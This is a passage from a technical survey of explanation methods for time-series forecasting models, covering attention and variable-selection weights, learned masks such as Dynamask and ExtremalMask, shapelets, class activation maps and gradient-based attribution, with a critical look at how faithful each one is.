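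This is a sensible way to find useful variables, but it explains something other than the forecast. Like TempShap's scores, q is available only after the event. Training also pulls the weights for each example towards the average ranking, which makes the ranking more stable but could obscure which variables mattered on an unusual day, when an operator most wants an explanation.

In 2018, Guo and Lin compared the ranking from an earlier version of the network, whose gates mix variables as IMV-Full's do, with the results of a Granger causality test. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. On the Beijing data, the test identified dew point, wind speed and pressure, and the network ranked the same three highest, with importances of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.073. The other methods they tried, including RETAIN, each missed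 at least one of these. The agreement makes the ranking more plausible, but the Granger test describes only the data, and a network can forecast well from a different set of variables.

Their artificial dataset is a better test, because they knew what drove the target. Of the ten accompanying series, only variables 2 and 3 mattered. The network ranked them first, with an importance of 0.18 each, but three irrelevant variables got 0.17, 0.15 and 0.13. Together, those three had more importance than the two real drivers, 0.45 against 0.36. A user who did not know the answer would have had no reason to treat only the top two as relevant.

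### Redundant variables trade weight

Dew point ranked as the most important variable for Beijing in a 2018 experiment, but in 2019 Guo and colleagues reported wind speed, pressure, snow and rain as the high-ranking variables. They explain that dew point and pressure are correlated, so pressure alone is enough for an accurate forecast. That is probably right, and it means that a low weight on dew point does not show that dew point is irrelevant. The two experiments also used different window lengths, 30 hours and 10 hours.

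A starker case comes from their stock market data, where the network forecast the NASDAQ 100 index from the share prices of 81 companies. The inputs included FOX and FOXA, two share classes of the same company. FOXA got an importance of 0.145 and FOX got 0.0002, although their prices move almost in step and the network could probably have used either. The highest importance, 0.18, went to the data storage company NetApp, while Apple, which counts for far more in the index, got 0.008. This network had the lowest error of the nine methods on that dataset, so an accurate forecast does not guarantee a sensible ranking of the inputs.

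Guo and colleagues also tested the ranking by keeping the top half of the variables and retraining. IMV-Tensor's error barely changed, going from 24.29 to 24.12 on the Beijing data and from 156.32 to 157.64 on data from an Italian solar plant. Choosing the variables by their correlation with the target gave slightly higher errors, 24.84 and 161.98. RETAIN's error on the Beijing data rose from 31.12 to 49.25.

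This is good evidence that the ranking helps someone decide which sensors to keep. It does not show what the original network relied on, because the retrained network can learn to get from pressure the information that the original got from dew point.

### Variable selection in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) keeps the variables apart for a much shorter time. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, designed it for forecasts that combine past measurements, fixed facts and inputs with a known future, such as holidays. At each time step t, a variable-selection network does the following:

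1. It turns each variable's value into a vector and passes it through a small network of its own, giving zₜₙ.
2. Another network reads the vectors of all the variables, together with the fixed facts, and produces a softmax weight vₜₙ for each variable.
3. It adds the weighted vectors into one: zₜ = Σₙ vₜₙ·zₜₙ.

The weight multiplies a vector that depends on one variable at one time step. The small networks end with a normalisation step that makes their outputs roughly similar in length. This reduces the problem Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT, where large weights multiplied short vectors.

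After the selection step, an LSTM processes the combined vectors in order, and an attention layer averages over time steps. Lim and colleagues changed this layer to make its weights easier to interpret. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own values, so the weights of different heads apply to different values. In the TFT, all heads share the same values and the layer averages their weights, so one matrix describes the whole layer and averaging the heads loses nothing. The TFT also has only one attention layer, so there are no layers to merge. These choices solve two of the problems with heat maps from the previous section.

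To rank variables, Lim and colleagues collected the selection weights over a whole test set and reported the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each variable. On grocery sales data, past sales had a median weight of 0.324 among the past inputs, and national holidays had 0.220 among the future inputs. They analyzed the attention weights separately, averaging them by time lag, and found daily peaks for electricity and road traffic.

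The selection weights are hard to compare, partly because fixed facts, past inputs and future inputs each have their own softmax. The weights add up to 1 within each group, so a weight of 0.2 in one group doesn't mean the same thing as 0.2 in another. The electricity dataset has only one fixed fact, the customer's identity, so its weight is 1.000 and would be even if the network did not use it afterwards. In the grocery data, Lim and colleagues highlighted weights above 0.1, including day of the month at 0.116, but an equal share among the eight future inputs is 0.125.

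Weight can also shift between overlapping variables here. In forecasts of stock market volatility, the future inputs were all calendar variables: a time index, day of the week, day of the month, week of the year and month. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the weight on day of the month ranged from 0.069 to 0.913, and the weight on month from 0.008 to 0.713. Lim and colleagues suggest that day of the month reflects a known effect at the turn of the month. It may, but week of the year nearly determines the month, so some of the movement could come from the network shifting weight between inputs that carry the same information.

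The most serious problem is that the model mixes variables after the selection step. The LSTM and the later layers are non-linear functions of the combined vector, so they can multiply temperature by the holiday flag after the weights are applied. Temperature and the flag could each have a weight of 0.3 in P, Q and R, even though Q ignores the flag. Skip connections also carry the LSTM's output around the attention layer, so part of the forecast never passes through the attention weights.

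Lim and colleagues replaced the selection weights for each example with coefficients that were the same for every forecast, then retrained the network. The loss for the 90th percentile forecast rose by 4.1 percent on average. This suggests that weights that adapt to the example help, but that a network without day-by-day selection does nearly as well. The small difference is a reason for caution when using the weights to explain a particular day.

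### One token per variable

A Transformer forecaster usually treats a time step, or a block of them, as a token, the unit that attention compares. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* describes how iTransformer instead compresses each variable's whole look-back window into one token and runs attention across the variables. With seven variables, the attention matrix is 7 × 7. The row for load gives the share of attention each variable's token receives when the network updates the token for load, so a user who wants to know what drives load can rank the variables along that row.

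The matrix has no time axis. Temperature at hour 1 and temperature at hour 3 are in the same token before attention starts, so the attention weight cannot show which of them mattered. The merging problem from the previous section also applies here, except that layers mix variables instead of hours. The row for load understates how much load depends on its own history, because a residual connection carries load's token forward without any attention weight. The layers after attention can compute P's product, as in the TFT.

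### A mask that is part of the forecast

*Information Bottleneck Learning*, the July 2026 study just mentioned, takes a stricter approach. Its forecaster, IB-Forecast, removes parts of the input before it makes the forecast, and the pattern of what remains is the explanation. It works in four stages:

1. It subtracts each variable's average over the window and divides by its standard deviation. It then subtracts a typical daily profile learned in training, which leaves the deviations from the usual pattern.
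2. It cuts each variable's deviations into patches of 12 time steps. A window of 96 steps and seven variables gives 56 patches.
3. A small Transformer, the gate network, estimates a probability for each patch, and a gate opens if the probability is above one half. Closed patches become zero.
4. A final network, the readout, forecasts the future deviations from the open patches only. IB-Forecast then adds back the daily profile and restores the average and the scale.

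Written as a formula, with m for the mask of open and closed gates and D for the deviations:

forecast = average + scale × (daily profile + readout(m × D))

When a gate is closed, the network treats the patch as if it had followed its usual pattern. The training loss penalizes any difference between the share of open gates and a budget, which the researchers set at 20 percent. The gates opened for 13.9 percent of the patches on ETTh1 (hourly readings from an electricity transformer), 16.8 percent on ETTm1 (the same kind of data every 15 minutes) and 20.4 percent on Weather (21 measurements from Jena). The forecasts stayed accurate, with an average squared error over five datasets of 0.344, compared with 0.343 for the best conventional forecaster and 0.420 for a TFT.

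This makes the mask part of the computation, but a closed patch can still influence the forecast in two ways. The average and the scale come from the whole window, including closed patches, and the gate network also takes closed patches as input when it selects which gates to open.

The researchers compared explanations with a matched-budget score. For each window, every method may select as many cells as IB-Forecast's mask does. They then ran the deletion and keep-only tests on those cells and divided the forecast change in each test by the change from replacing the whole window. The score is the deletion result minus the keep-only result, and an ideal explanation scores about 1.

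| Explanation | Forecaster it explains | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own mask | IB-Forecast | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Replacing one patch at a time | IB-Forecast | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Random ranking | IB-Forecast | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.59 |
| Exact contributions | DLinear | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Exact patch contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Attention × variable selection | TFT | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |

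Dynamask and ExtremalMask, which search for a mask after the model is trained, scored at most 0.39 on IB-Forecast. The researchers conclude that their own mask gives a faithful explanation but that a transparent design alone does not.

### How far to trust the scores

IB-Forecast's high score follows almost entirely from its design. The test replaces a deleted patch with the usual pattern at the window's own average and scale, as a closed gate does. If the test deletes every open patch, the readout gets the same input as when the whole window is blank, so the deletion score is 1. If the test keeps only the open patches, the readout gets the same input as before, so the keep-only score is 0. The total is below 1 presumably because the gate network reads the altered window and sometimes opens different gates. The result confirms that the network works as intended, but the other methods' designs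 did not guarantee them a high score.

The score also rewards concentration. If a forecaster adds up ten equal inputs, a correct explanation gives each a tenth of the credit. With a budget of two inputs, deleting those two moves the forecast by 0.2 of the total and keeping only those two moves it by 0.8, so the correct explanation scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

This probably held back DLinear, a linear forecaster whose contributions can be read directly from its coefficients. The contributions are exact but scored only 0.39 on ETTh1, because the forecast draws on the whole window. PatchDecomp also splits its forecast into an exact sum, and it scored below zero on two datasets. The extreme case is a version of IB-Forecast trained without the budget penalty. It opened every gate and scored 1.0, which the researchers rightly call meaningless because the mask selected everything.

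The TFT's scores should be read with even more caution. The researchers tuned the network on validation data, as they did their own model, but it was a reduced reimplementation without static inputs, known future inputs or percentile forecasts. It also had to forecast every variable at once, whereas the original forecasts one target. The researchers scored a map made by multiplying attention weights by selection weights, while Lim and colleagues had read the two separately, as averages over many forecasts.

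The −1.48 also comes mostly from the test that keeps only the top-ranked cells. On ETTh1, deleting those cells moved the TFT's forecast 0.80 times as far as blanking the whole window did, more than the 0.59 for DLinear, so they did matter. But keeping only those cells moved the forecast 2.28 times as far as blanking the whole window. The map may have left out other important cells, or the network may react badly to a mostly blank window. Scoring a random ranking on the same TFT would have helped to separate these explanations, but the table's random ranking is for IB-Forecast. The four forecasters are all different functions, so a gap between their scores reflects both the quality of the map and the behaviour of the network.

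*Information Bottleneck Learning* includes a second test that avoids these problems. The researchers generated artificial series in which they knew which cells affected the future, then checked whether each explanation ranked those cells above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, IB-Forecast scored 0.91 for short pulses, PatchDecomp 0.90 and the TFT 0.55. The TFT scored between 0.49 and 0.55 in all three versions of the test. These results give some independent support to the verdict on the TFT's map, at least for this reimplementation and this way of combining the weights. PatchDecomp's 0.90 also shows that an explanation can locate the right cells and still get a poor matched-budget score.

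The artificial series share IB-Forecast's structure of an average, a scale and a daily profile, which favours the method. One version also tests redundancy by including a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same variable. A good mask should select the original. IB-Forecast scored 0.88 on this test, but only when the researchers set the weight on one of its training penalties to 0.1. With a weight of 0.02 it scored between 0.09 and 0.36, which means its mask tended to select the copy. The forecasters for ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather used 0.02. The same setting may act differently on other data, but the mask's score on real data does not show that it chose the better of two redundant inputs.

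The readout is the biggest limitation for someone who wants to know which variable drove a forecast. It processes each variable separately, so the load forecast uses only load's open patches, not temperature's. Other variables can affect the load forecast only through the gate network, and the mask doesn't show that influence. The artificial data also has no effects between variables. So although the mask has a row for every variable, it mostly shows when each variable's own history mattered to its forecast.

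### Setting variable weights to zero

*CVTA* (October 2026) tests weights over variables more directly. Its forecaster predicts irregular hospital measurements and, like iTransformer, uses attention across variables. For each prediction, the researchers set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and measured the change in error. On a dataset of intensive-care records with 37 variables, the forecaster's usual squared error is about 0.0023. Removing the three largest weights raised it by 0.0417 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while removing the three smallest changed it by about −0.00001.

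Error rose for all 20 of the variables listed, with increases ranging from about a fifth for troponin I (a marker of heart damage) to more than a hundredfold for oxygen saturation. Attention weights can therefore matter a great deal to a forecaster's output. This doesn't conflict with the TFT's poor scores, because the CVTA test changes the weights and leaves the measurements alone, whereas the matched-budget test changes the inputs. Weights can be essential to a network's computation and still poorly indicate which inputs matter.

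The comparison between removing the three largest and the three smallest weights is an easy test to pass, because the smallest softmax weights are often already close to zero and removing them should change little. The researchers did not try removing three random variables. Rescaling the remaining weights could also add to the error. In one forecast of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the three largest weights add up to 0.91, so removing them would multiply each of the others by about 11. Such weights may never have occurred in training.

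The creatinine forecast also shows that a large attention weight can explain little of a prediction. The last measurement was 8.89 and CVTA predicted 9.34. Creatinine itself had an attention weight of 0.84, but the network adds the last measurement to the forecast outside the attention layers, so the attention weights apply only to the remaining 0.45.

Those weights also don't depend on the measured values. CVTA computes them from the identity of the variables, the time since each was last measured, and whether earlier measurements exist. Two patients with the same measurement times would get the same attention weights even if one had normal bicarbonate and the other had a dangerously low level. A doctor who saw a large weight on bicarbonate could conclude that the network uses bicarbonate at that point, but not that this patient's reading moved the forecast.

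## Finding salient sub-sequences and regions

Several methods explain a model's output by picking out a contiguous stretch of the series, or a small set of cells, that accounts for it. In a chart of last week's electricity load, for example, the stretch might be Tuesday's evening peak. Readers can see the result shaded on a plot. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, so some need changes before they can explain a forecast.

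### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short stretch of a series whose shape separates one class of series from another. Ye and Keogh (2009) introduced the idea in *Time Series Shapelets*, using leaves from stinging nettles and a similar plant, the false nettle. They turned each leaf's outline into a one-dimensional series. Comparing whole outlines worked little better than guessing, partly because insects had bitten some of the leaves. A short stretch near the stem separated the species, because a stinging nettle's stem meets the leaf at almost a right angle.

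Their search for the best shapelet has four steps:

1. Take every contiguous stretch of every training series as a candidate, within a minimum and a maximum length.
2. Slide the candidate along each series and record the distance at the best match.
3. Sort the series by this distance and try a threshold between each pair of neighbours.
4. Keep the candidate and threshold with the highest information gain, which is the entropy of the classes before the split minus the weighted average entropy after it.

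Entropy measures how mixed the classes are. If five of ten days ended in a demand peak, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose a threshold puts four of the peak days on one side, leaving one peak day and five ordinary days on the other. The first side has an entropy of 0 and the second 0.65, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. The gain is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61, compared with 1 for a perfect split.

A dataset of 200 series with 275 steps each has 7,480,200 candidate sub-sequences. Ye and Keogh estimated that a brute-force search would take three days, and they cut that time drastically by abandoning poor candidates early.

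A shapelet describes how classes in a dataset differ, not what a separately trained network computes. Applying shapelets to a forecaster would require turning its forecasts into classes, such as "above 8" and "8 or below", and searching for a shape that separates the input windows, which would discard the exact size of each forecast. The best-match distance also ignores where in the window the shape occurs, although a steep rise in load at 6 a.m. and one at 6 p.m. mean different things for the next hour. Explanations of forecasts can still use contiguous stretches, with limits on their length, as the unit of explanation.

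### Class activation maps

Class activation maps start from a trained network. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe a version for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors called filters along the series. Filter k produces an activation Aₖ(t) at each time step. The network averages each filter's activations over time and multiplies the averages by a set of weights for each class. The map for class c applies the same weights before averaging:

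score(t) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · Aₖ(t)

This carries over to forecasting fairly easily. If the forecaster ends in the same kind of averaging and linear layer, the weights for one step of the horizon replace the weights for a class, and the average of the map plus a constant equals the forecast for that step. The scores are signed, so they show whether an hour raised or lowered the forecast.

But each hour has only one score. The filters usually read all the variables together, so the resort forecasters P, Q and R could all have the same contributions of 0, 0, 6 and 2. Each activation also covers several neighbouring steps, which blurs the edges of a highlighted stretch.

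### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search for the important cells directly. Their method, Dynamask, fits a mask with one value m between 0 and 1 for every cell of the grid. A value of 1 keeps the cell, 0 replaces it, and values in between mix the two:

new x = m · x + (1 − m) · μ

Here μ is a moving average of the same variable over the W steps on either side of the cell. For forecasting, where later values are unknown, the researchers suggest a second version that averages only the cell and the W steps before it. A third version blurs the series more strongly as m gets smaller.

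Dynamask then adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise three terms:

loss = (forecast from masked input − original forecast)² + λₐ · area term + λ꜀ · smoothness term

The area term sets how much of the input the mask may keep. It sorts the mask values and compares them with a target list in which a chosen fraction a are ones and the rest are zeros. With the resort's 12 cells and a = 0.25, the target is nine zeros and three ones. A mask with these values in any order has no penalty, while a mask with 0.25 everywhere has a penalty of 2.25, so the term also pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

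The smoothness term adds up the jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps, separately for each variable. A run of kept hours in the middle of the window adds 2 to the penalty however long it is, and two separate runs add 4. The mask therefore favours continuous stretches.

The user can fit masks for several values of a and take the smallest mask that keeps the squared difference below a tolerance. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this an extremal mask.

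The replacement value can determine which variables the mask selects. Suppose the resort's temperature was 1, 2 and 3 over the first three hours, and the holiday flag was 1 throughout. The table shows the forecasts after replacing one cell, either with zero or with the variable's average over that hour and the two before it. All three forecasts are 8 before the replacement.

| Cell replaced | Replacement | P | Q | R |
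|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at hour 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Temperature at hour 3 | Average, 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Holiday flag at hour 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Holiday flag at hour 3 | Average, 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The moving average of a constant is the same constant, so replacing the flag with its moving average changes nothing. Dynamask would drop the flag from the mask even for P, which depends on it. The same would happen with a patient's age or any other input that doesn't change within the window.

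Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on a function of 50 variables over 50 time steps, for which they had chosen the relevant cells. When only a few variables mattered, its recall, the share of relevant cells found, averaged 0.58 over all cut-off scores, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for four other methods. This measure favours Dynamask because averaging over cut-offs rewards scores close to 1, which its area term produces.

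In a second test, a hidden state determined which of three variables mattered at each step. Dynamask marked 32 percent of the cells as relevant, close to the correct one third, while integrated gradients, a method based on the network's gradients, marked 87 percent. The two scored almost the same, 0.93 and 0.91, on a measure that uses only the ranking of the cells, so Dynamask's main advantage here was marking fewer irrelevant cells.

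### Learning the replacement

A moving average also fails on regular patterns. If a series spikes every day and we want to know whether the third spike matters, averaging flattens that spike and gives the model a strange input. The output may then change a lot even if one more ordinary spike matters little. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) proposes ExtremalMask, which learns a replacement value for each cell. A small bidirectional recurrent network generates these values from the whole window, so it can fill the gap with another spike.

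Enguehard trains the mask and this network together:

loss = λ₁ · Σ|m| + λ₂ · Σ|replacement| + difference between the two predictions

The middle term pulls the replacements towards zero, which prevents the network from copying the original input into them. If the network could do that, the mask could be 0 everywhere without changing the prediction, and the explanation would mark no input as important. Zero is a sensible target when it is a typical value, as it is after standardising the data. ExtremalMask also drops Dynamask's area term, because choosing the fraction a means training several masks.

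When Enguehard repeated the hidden-state test, ExtremalMask scored 0.885 for precision, the share of marked cells that are relevant, and 0.781 for recall, against 0.711 and 0.763 for Dynamask. In the original paper, Dynamask had a precision of 0.88. Integrated gradients had 0.56 precision and 0.78 recall in the original paper, but 0.92 and 0.45 in Enguehard's. The details of the test seem to matter about as much as the choice between the two mask methods.

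With a learned replacement, a zero in the mask also does not guarantee that a cell's information is removed, because the network that fills the gaps has read the original window, including the cells it replaces. The penalty discourages the network from passing that information through the replacement but does not rule it out.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that both mask methods gave steady scores over time, with higher values close to the onset of organ failure. Steady scores are easier for a doctor to follow, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness because Dynamask has a term that smooths them. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) instead learns replacements that move a series towards examples with a contrasting outcome. For a forecast, the user has to define what counts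 as a contrasting outcome.

### Series Saliency and forecasts

*Series Saliency* (Pan, Hu and Zhu, 2020) introduces a mask method for forecasting. It treats the look-back window as an image, with time on one axis and variables on the other, and replaces parts of it with a constant, noise or a blurred copy. A mask value of 1 means that the cell is replaced, which is the reverse of Dynamask's convention.

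The method works in two stages. In the first, Pan and colleagues train the forecaster and a mask together, so the forecaster learns from partly disturbed inputs. This lowered the forecast error in most of their comparisons. In the second, they freeze the forecaster and search for a small, smooth region whose replacement makes the forecast as bad as possible:

loss = −(forecast error) + λ₁ · mask size + λ₂ · roughness

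This explains the forecast's error rather than the forecast, so the search can miss an input that contributed heavily if removing it would make the forecast more accurate. Measuring the distance from the original forecast instead, as Dynamask does, explains the forecast itself.

The roughness term also penalises differences between neighbouring variables. If temperature is next to wind speed in the grid, a high score for temperature tends to raise the score for wind speed, and reordering the variables changes the map. Pan and colleagues recommend the full term only where the order of the variables is meaningful, as with neighbouring stations. For other data they smooth only over time, then reorder the variables so that those with similar scores are next to each other.

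As a check, they replaced the network with a linear model that reads only the latest 50 time steps. The map highlighted particular variables within those 50 steps and was uniform over the older ones. It therefore found the right stretch of time, but the check doesn't show whether it found the right variables. The other examples are also visual. On electricity data, for instance, scores were high for a customer with a regular rhythm and low for one without.

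### Replacements that resemble real data

Recent work tries to keep the altered series realistic. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extend TimeX++, an explainer for classifiers. The new version works as follows:

1. An extractor network gives each cell a probability of being kept and samples a mask from these probabilities.
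2. The method fills the removed cells with values drawn from the data.
3. A generator network turns the result into a smooth series that resembles the training data.
4. Training adjusts both networks until the classifier makes the same prediction for the generated series as for the original.

A continuity term favours unbroken stretches, as in Dynamask. Another term pulls each cell's probability towards a preset value, 0.5 by default. With that default, the term alone doesn't favour a small mask, because it is lowest when every probability is 0.5.

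Zheng and colleagues tested TimeX++ on artificial data with known answers, using a score that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect map. On LowVar, where the clue is a stretch of low variance, TimeX++ scored 0.947, its predecessor TimeX 0.867, integrated gradients 0.869 and Dynamask 0.139. Dynamask may have scored low because a moving average barely changes such a stretch. The lead of TimeX++ was smaller on a dataset with four variables, where it scored 0.759 and TimeX scored 0.688.

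The extension also produces counterfactuals, altered inputs that lead to a different prediction. It changes only the cells inside the mask until the classifier gives a chosen class. On LowVar this worked for 98.5 percent of examples, with a mask covering 17.5 percent of the cells. Unlike a mask, a counterfactual shows the direction of an effect. With a forecaster, the user could choose a target value instead of a class and ask, for example, which change would raise the forecast by 2, but Zheng and colleagues tested only classifiers.

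Because the generator receives the mask as well as the kept cells, it could learn to put a typical pattern for the predicted class in the gaps. The prediction would then stay the same even if the kept cells held little of the evidence for it. Penalizing the generator's output for straying from the filled-in series limits this risk.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also describes what each region contains. A cardiologist reads a heartbeat as named waves, not as separate samples, so GRAIL divides the signal into such regions and describes each with a few features. The default features are level, trend, scale and peak, and for heart signals they include the height and width of the main spike. To remove a feature, GRAIL generates a plausible new version of the region without that feature's observed value. It then uses a variant of Shapley values to divide the prediction among features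 and regions.

An explanation can therefore point to the height of the spike as well as its location. GRAIL also scores fixed facts, such as a patient's age, on the same scale. In a classifier for thickened heart muscle, age had an average contribution of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the main spike. GRAIL could similarly score a forecaster's holiday flag alongside regions such as the morning rise and the evening peak, but Menadjiev and colleagues also tested only classifiers, and they have not yet studied whether experts find the explanations useful.

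Their comparison shows that a method's score depends heavily on what replaces the removed input. They scored each method by how well its importance ranking matched the changes in the output when parts of the input were removed. On artificial data, GRAIL scored 0.872 when the test generated realistic replacements, and the other methods scored between −0.40 and −0.11. When the test used conventional replacements, GRAIL fell to −0.184 and most of the others scored around 0.5. Each kind of method did best when the test removed input the same way the method does.

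### Masks over hours and masks over cells

A mask over time has one value per step, so it keeps or replaces all variables together. A mask over cells, as used by Dynamask, ExtremalMask and Series Saliency, has one value for each variable at each step. Class activation maps have the same limits as a mask over time.

When masked inputs are replaced with zeros, the smallest mask over hours that exactly preserves the resort forecast keeps hours 3 and 4 for P, Q and R. The smallest mask over cells keeps the load at hour 4 and the temperature at hour 3 for Q, and adds the holiday flag at hour 3 for P and R. The cell mask distinguishes Q from the other two, but it does not distinguish P, which multiplies temperature by the flag, from R, which adds them. A mask over hours can show which hours matter, and a mask over cells can also suggest which variables matter, but neither shows how the variables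 combine.

A saliency map that scores every variable at every time step may reliably identify only the important time steps. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested saliency methods on artificial data with classifiers that were more than 95 percent accurate. When only a few time steps were informative, the methods identified those steps but failed to identify which variables within them were informative.

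### Why a region does not settle the variable

Redundancy is one reason. A mask needs to keep only one of the two redundant thermometers, A or B, to preserve the forecast 2·max(A, B), and which one it keeps may depend only on noise or the starting values.

A search for the smallest change that ruins the forecast has the opposite weakness. It finds both thermometers because it must remove both. But in the product 2·T3·H3, removing either the temperature or the flag reduces the term to 0, so the search needs to mark only one of them.

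| What the forecaster computes | Smallest mask that preserves the forecast | Smallest mask that ruins the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2·max(A, B) | Keeps A or B | Removes A and B |
| 2·T3·H3 | Keeps T3 and H3 | Removes T3 or H3 |

Dynamask normally uses the first kind of search and Series Saliency uses the second. Running both searches on the same forecast is a useful check, because a variable that appears in only one mask may be redundant or may interact with other variables.

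A mask also doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. In the German load forecast for 7 January, the mask could give a value near 1 to both the holiday flag and the previous day's load, although they moved the forecast in opposite directions. To find the direction of each region's effect, the user has to replace the regions one at a time and see which way the forecast moves.

### Patterns with no location

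All of these methods assume that the evidence is in particular parts of the window. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, examined the case where the evidence is a property of the whole series, such as its dominant frequency. An extended version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), describes ten experiments with artificial series. In four, the class depended on a shape at the start, middle, end or a random position. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the waves that made up the series.

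The classifiers mostly learned these latent properties. A convolutional network reached 96 percent accuracy for both frequency and phase, and nearly 100 percent for amplitude. But the saliency maps for these properties were not interpretable, whether they came from gradient methods or from methods that alter the input.

This matters for forecasting because many series have daily and weekly cycles. A week of history contains seven copies of a daily cycle, so even if a forecaster relies on that cycle, removing one copy may change the forecast little. ExtremalMask would probably replace the missing peak with another ordinary one and score the original as unimportant. That score would be right for the single peak, but the map would not show that the forecast depends on the daily cycle.

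The extended study recommends trying several kinds of methods. If they all highlight one segment, the informative feature is probably a local shape. If the maps are diffuse or unreadable, the study suggests looking at counterfactuals, or extracting properties such as frequency and explaining a model that takes them as inputs. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, also argue that a dominant frequency is hard to show in a plot over time. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to score frequencies directly, or the components of any other reversible, differentiable transformation of the series.

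### Choosing the settings

The first choice is the segment length or the strength of the smoothness term. The range to try should come from the process, such as a few hours for a morning rise in load. If the best segment always has the maximum allowed length, the limit is probably too low. Isolated cells scattered across the window suggest too little smoothing. It is also a warning sign if the result changes when the segment boundaries shift by a few steps. On one set of heart recordings, moving GRAIL's automatically chosen boundaries to cleaner cut points raised its faithfulness score from 0.34 to 0.73.

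The replacement should remove the information without creating an impossible input. A good first test is to replace a whole variable that the forecaster is known to use. If the forecast doesn't change, the replacement has probably left the information in place, as the moving average did with the holiday flag. Values that never occur in the data, such as a flag of 0.4, are a sign that the replacement is creating impossible inputs. Repeating the explanation with a second reasonable replacement also helps, because the choice can affect the results. When Zheng and colleagues removed the top 10 percent of cells that Dynamask had marked in brain recordings, the classifier scored 0.816 when they replaced the cells with averages and 0.361 when they used zeros.

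The area limit should be set last, because the right size depends on the other two settings. The user can fit masks for several values of a and plot how far each one's forecast is from the original. The limit is too tight if the forecast is still far off, and too loose if many of the kept cells can be removed without changing the forecast. The tolerance for these differences should be in the units of the forecast, and the forecaster's usual error is a sensible starting point. A cell that appears in the mask at 10 percent and disappears at 20 percent suggests that the search is unstable or that another input carries the same information.

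## Scoring every variable at every time step

Unlike the masks in the previous section, gradient and occlusion maps score each variable at each hour directly, without searching for a set of cells to keep. The scores seem to show both when the model looks and which variables matter, but the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, mentioned above, gives reason to doubt what they show about variables.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion

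Let f be the forecast for one step of the horizon, x the look-back window and x′ the baseline window. For variable d at time t, the common scores are:

- gradient = ∂f(x) / ∂x(t,d)
- integrated gradients = (x(t,d) − x′(t,d)) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(t,d)] dα
- occlusion = f(x) − f(x with x(t,d) replaced by x′(t,d))

The gradient measures how fast the forecast changes when the cell's value changes slightly. Integrated gradients moves the whole window in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values, where α is the fraction of the distance covered. It averages the cell's gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the cell's total change in value. Occlusion replaces one cell and records the change in the forecast. Some researchers use that name only for replacing blocks of cells, and call the single-cell version feature ablation or omission.

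The table shows how the scores differ for the resort forecasters. Each entry lists the scores for the temperature at hour 3, the holiday flag at hour 3 and the load at hour 4, computed with a baseline of 0.

| Score | P = 0.5·L4 + 2·T3·H3 | Q = 0.5·L4 + 2·T3 | R = 0.5·L4 + T3 + 3·H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 6, 0.5 | 2, 0, 0.5 | 1, 3, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3, 2 | 6, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
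| Occlusion | 6, 6, 2 | 6, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

In P, the flag's gradient is three times the temperature's, but a gradient measures the change in the forecast per unit of input, and the two inputs have different units. If temperature were in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, its gradient would shrink from 2 to 1.1, even though the forecasts would stay the same. Gradients of different variables are comparable only once the inputs are standardised.

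Integrated gradients doesn't depend on the units, and its scores always add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast, which is 8 here. But it splits P's product evenly between temperature and flag, so P and R get identical scores. Occlusion gives them different scores. In P, the temperature and the flag each get the full 6, so the scores add up to 14 for a forecast of 8. An excess like that suggests some cells act jointly. With redundant inputs, such as the two matching thermometers, occlusion's scores are too low instead, and both inputs get zero.

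### The baseline for a single cell

Integrated gradients and occlusion give a cell a score of zero whenever its value equals the baseline. On a working day the holiday flag is 0 and P forecasts 2, so with a baseline of 0 the flag scores 0. With a baseline of 1, its occlusion score is 2 − 8 = −6, because the forecast would be 6 higher on a holiday. Both scores are correct, but an operator asking why the forecast is low needs the second. A zero baseline causes the same problem for average values when inputs are standardised, because zero then represents the average.

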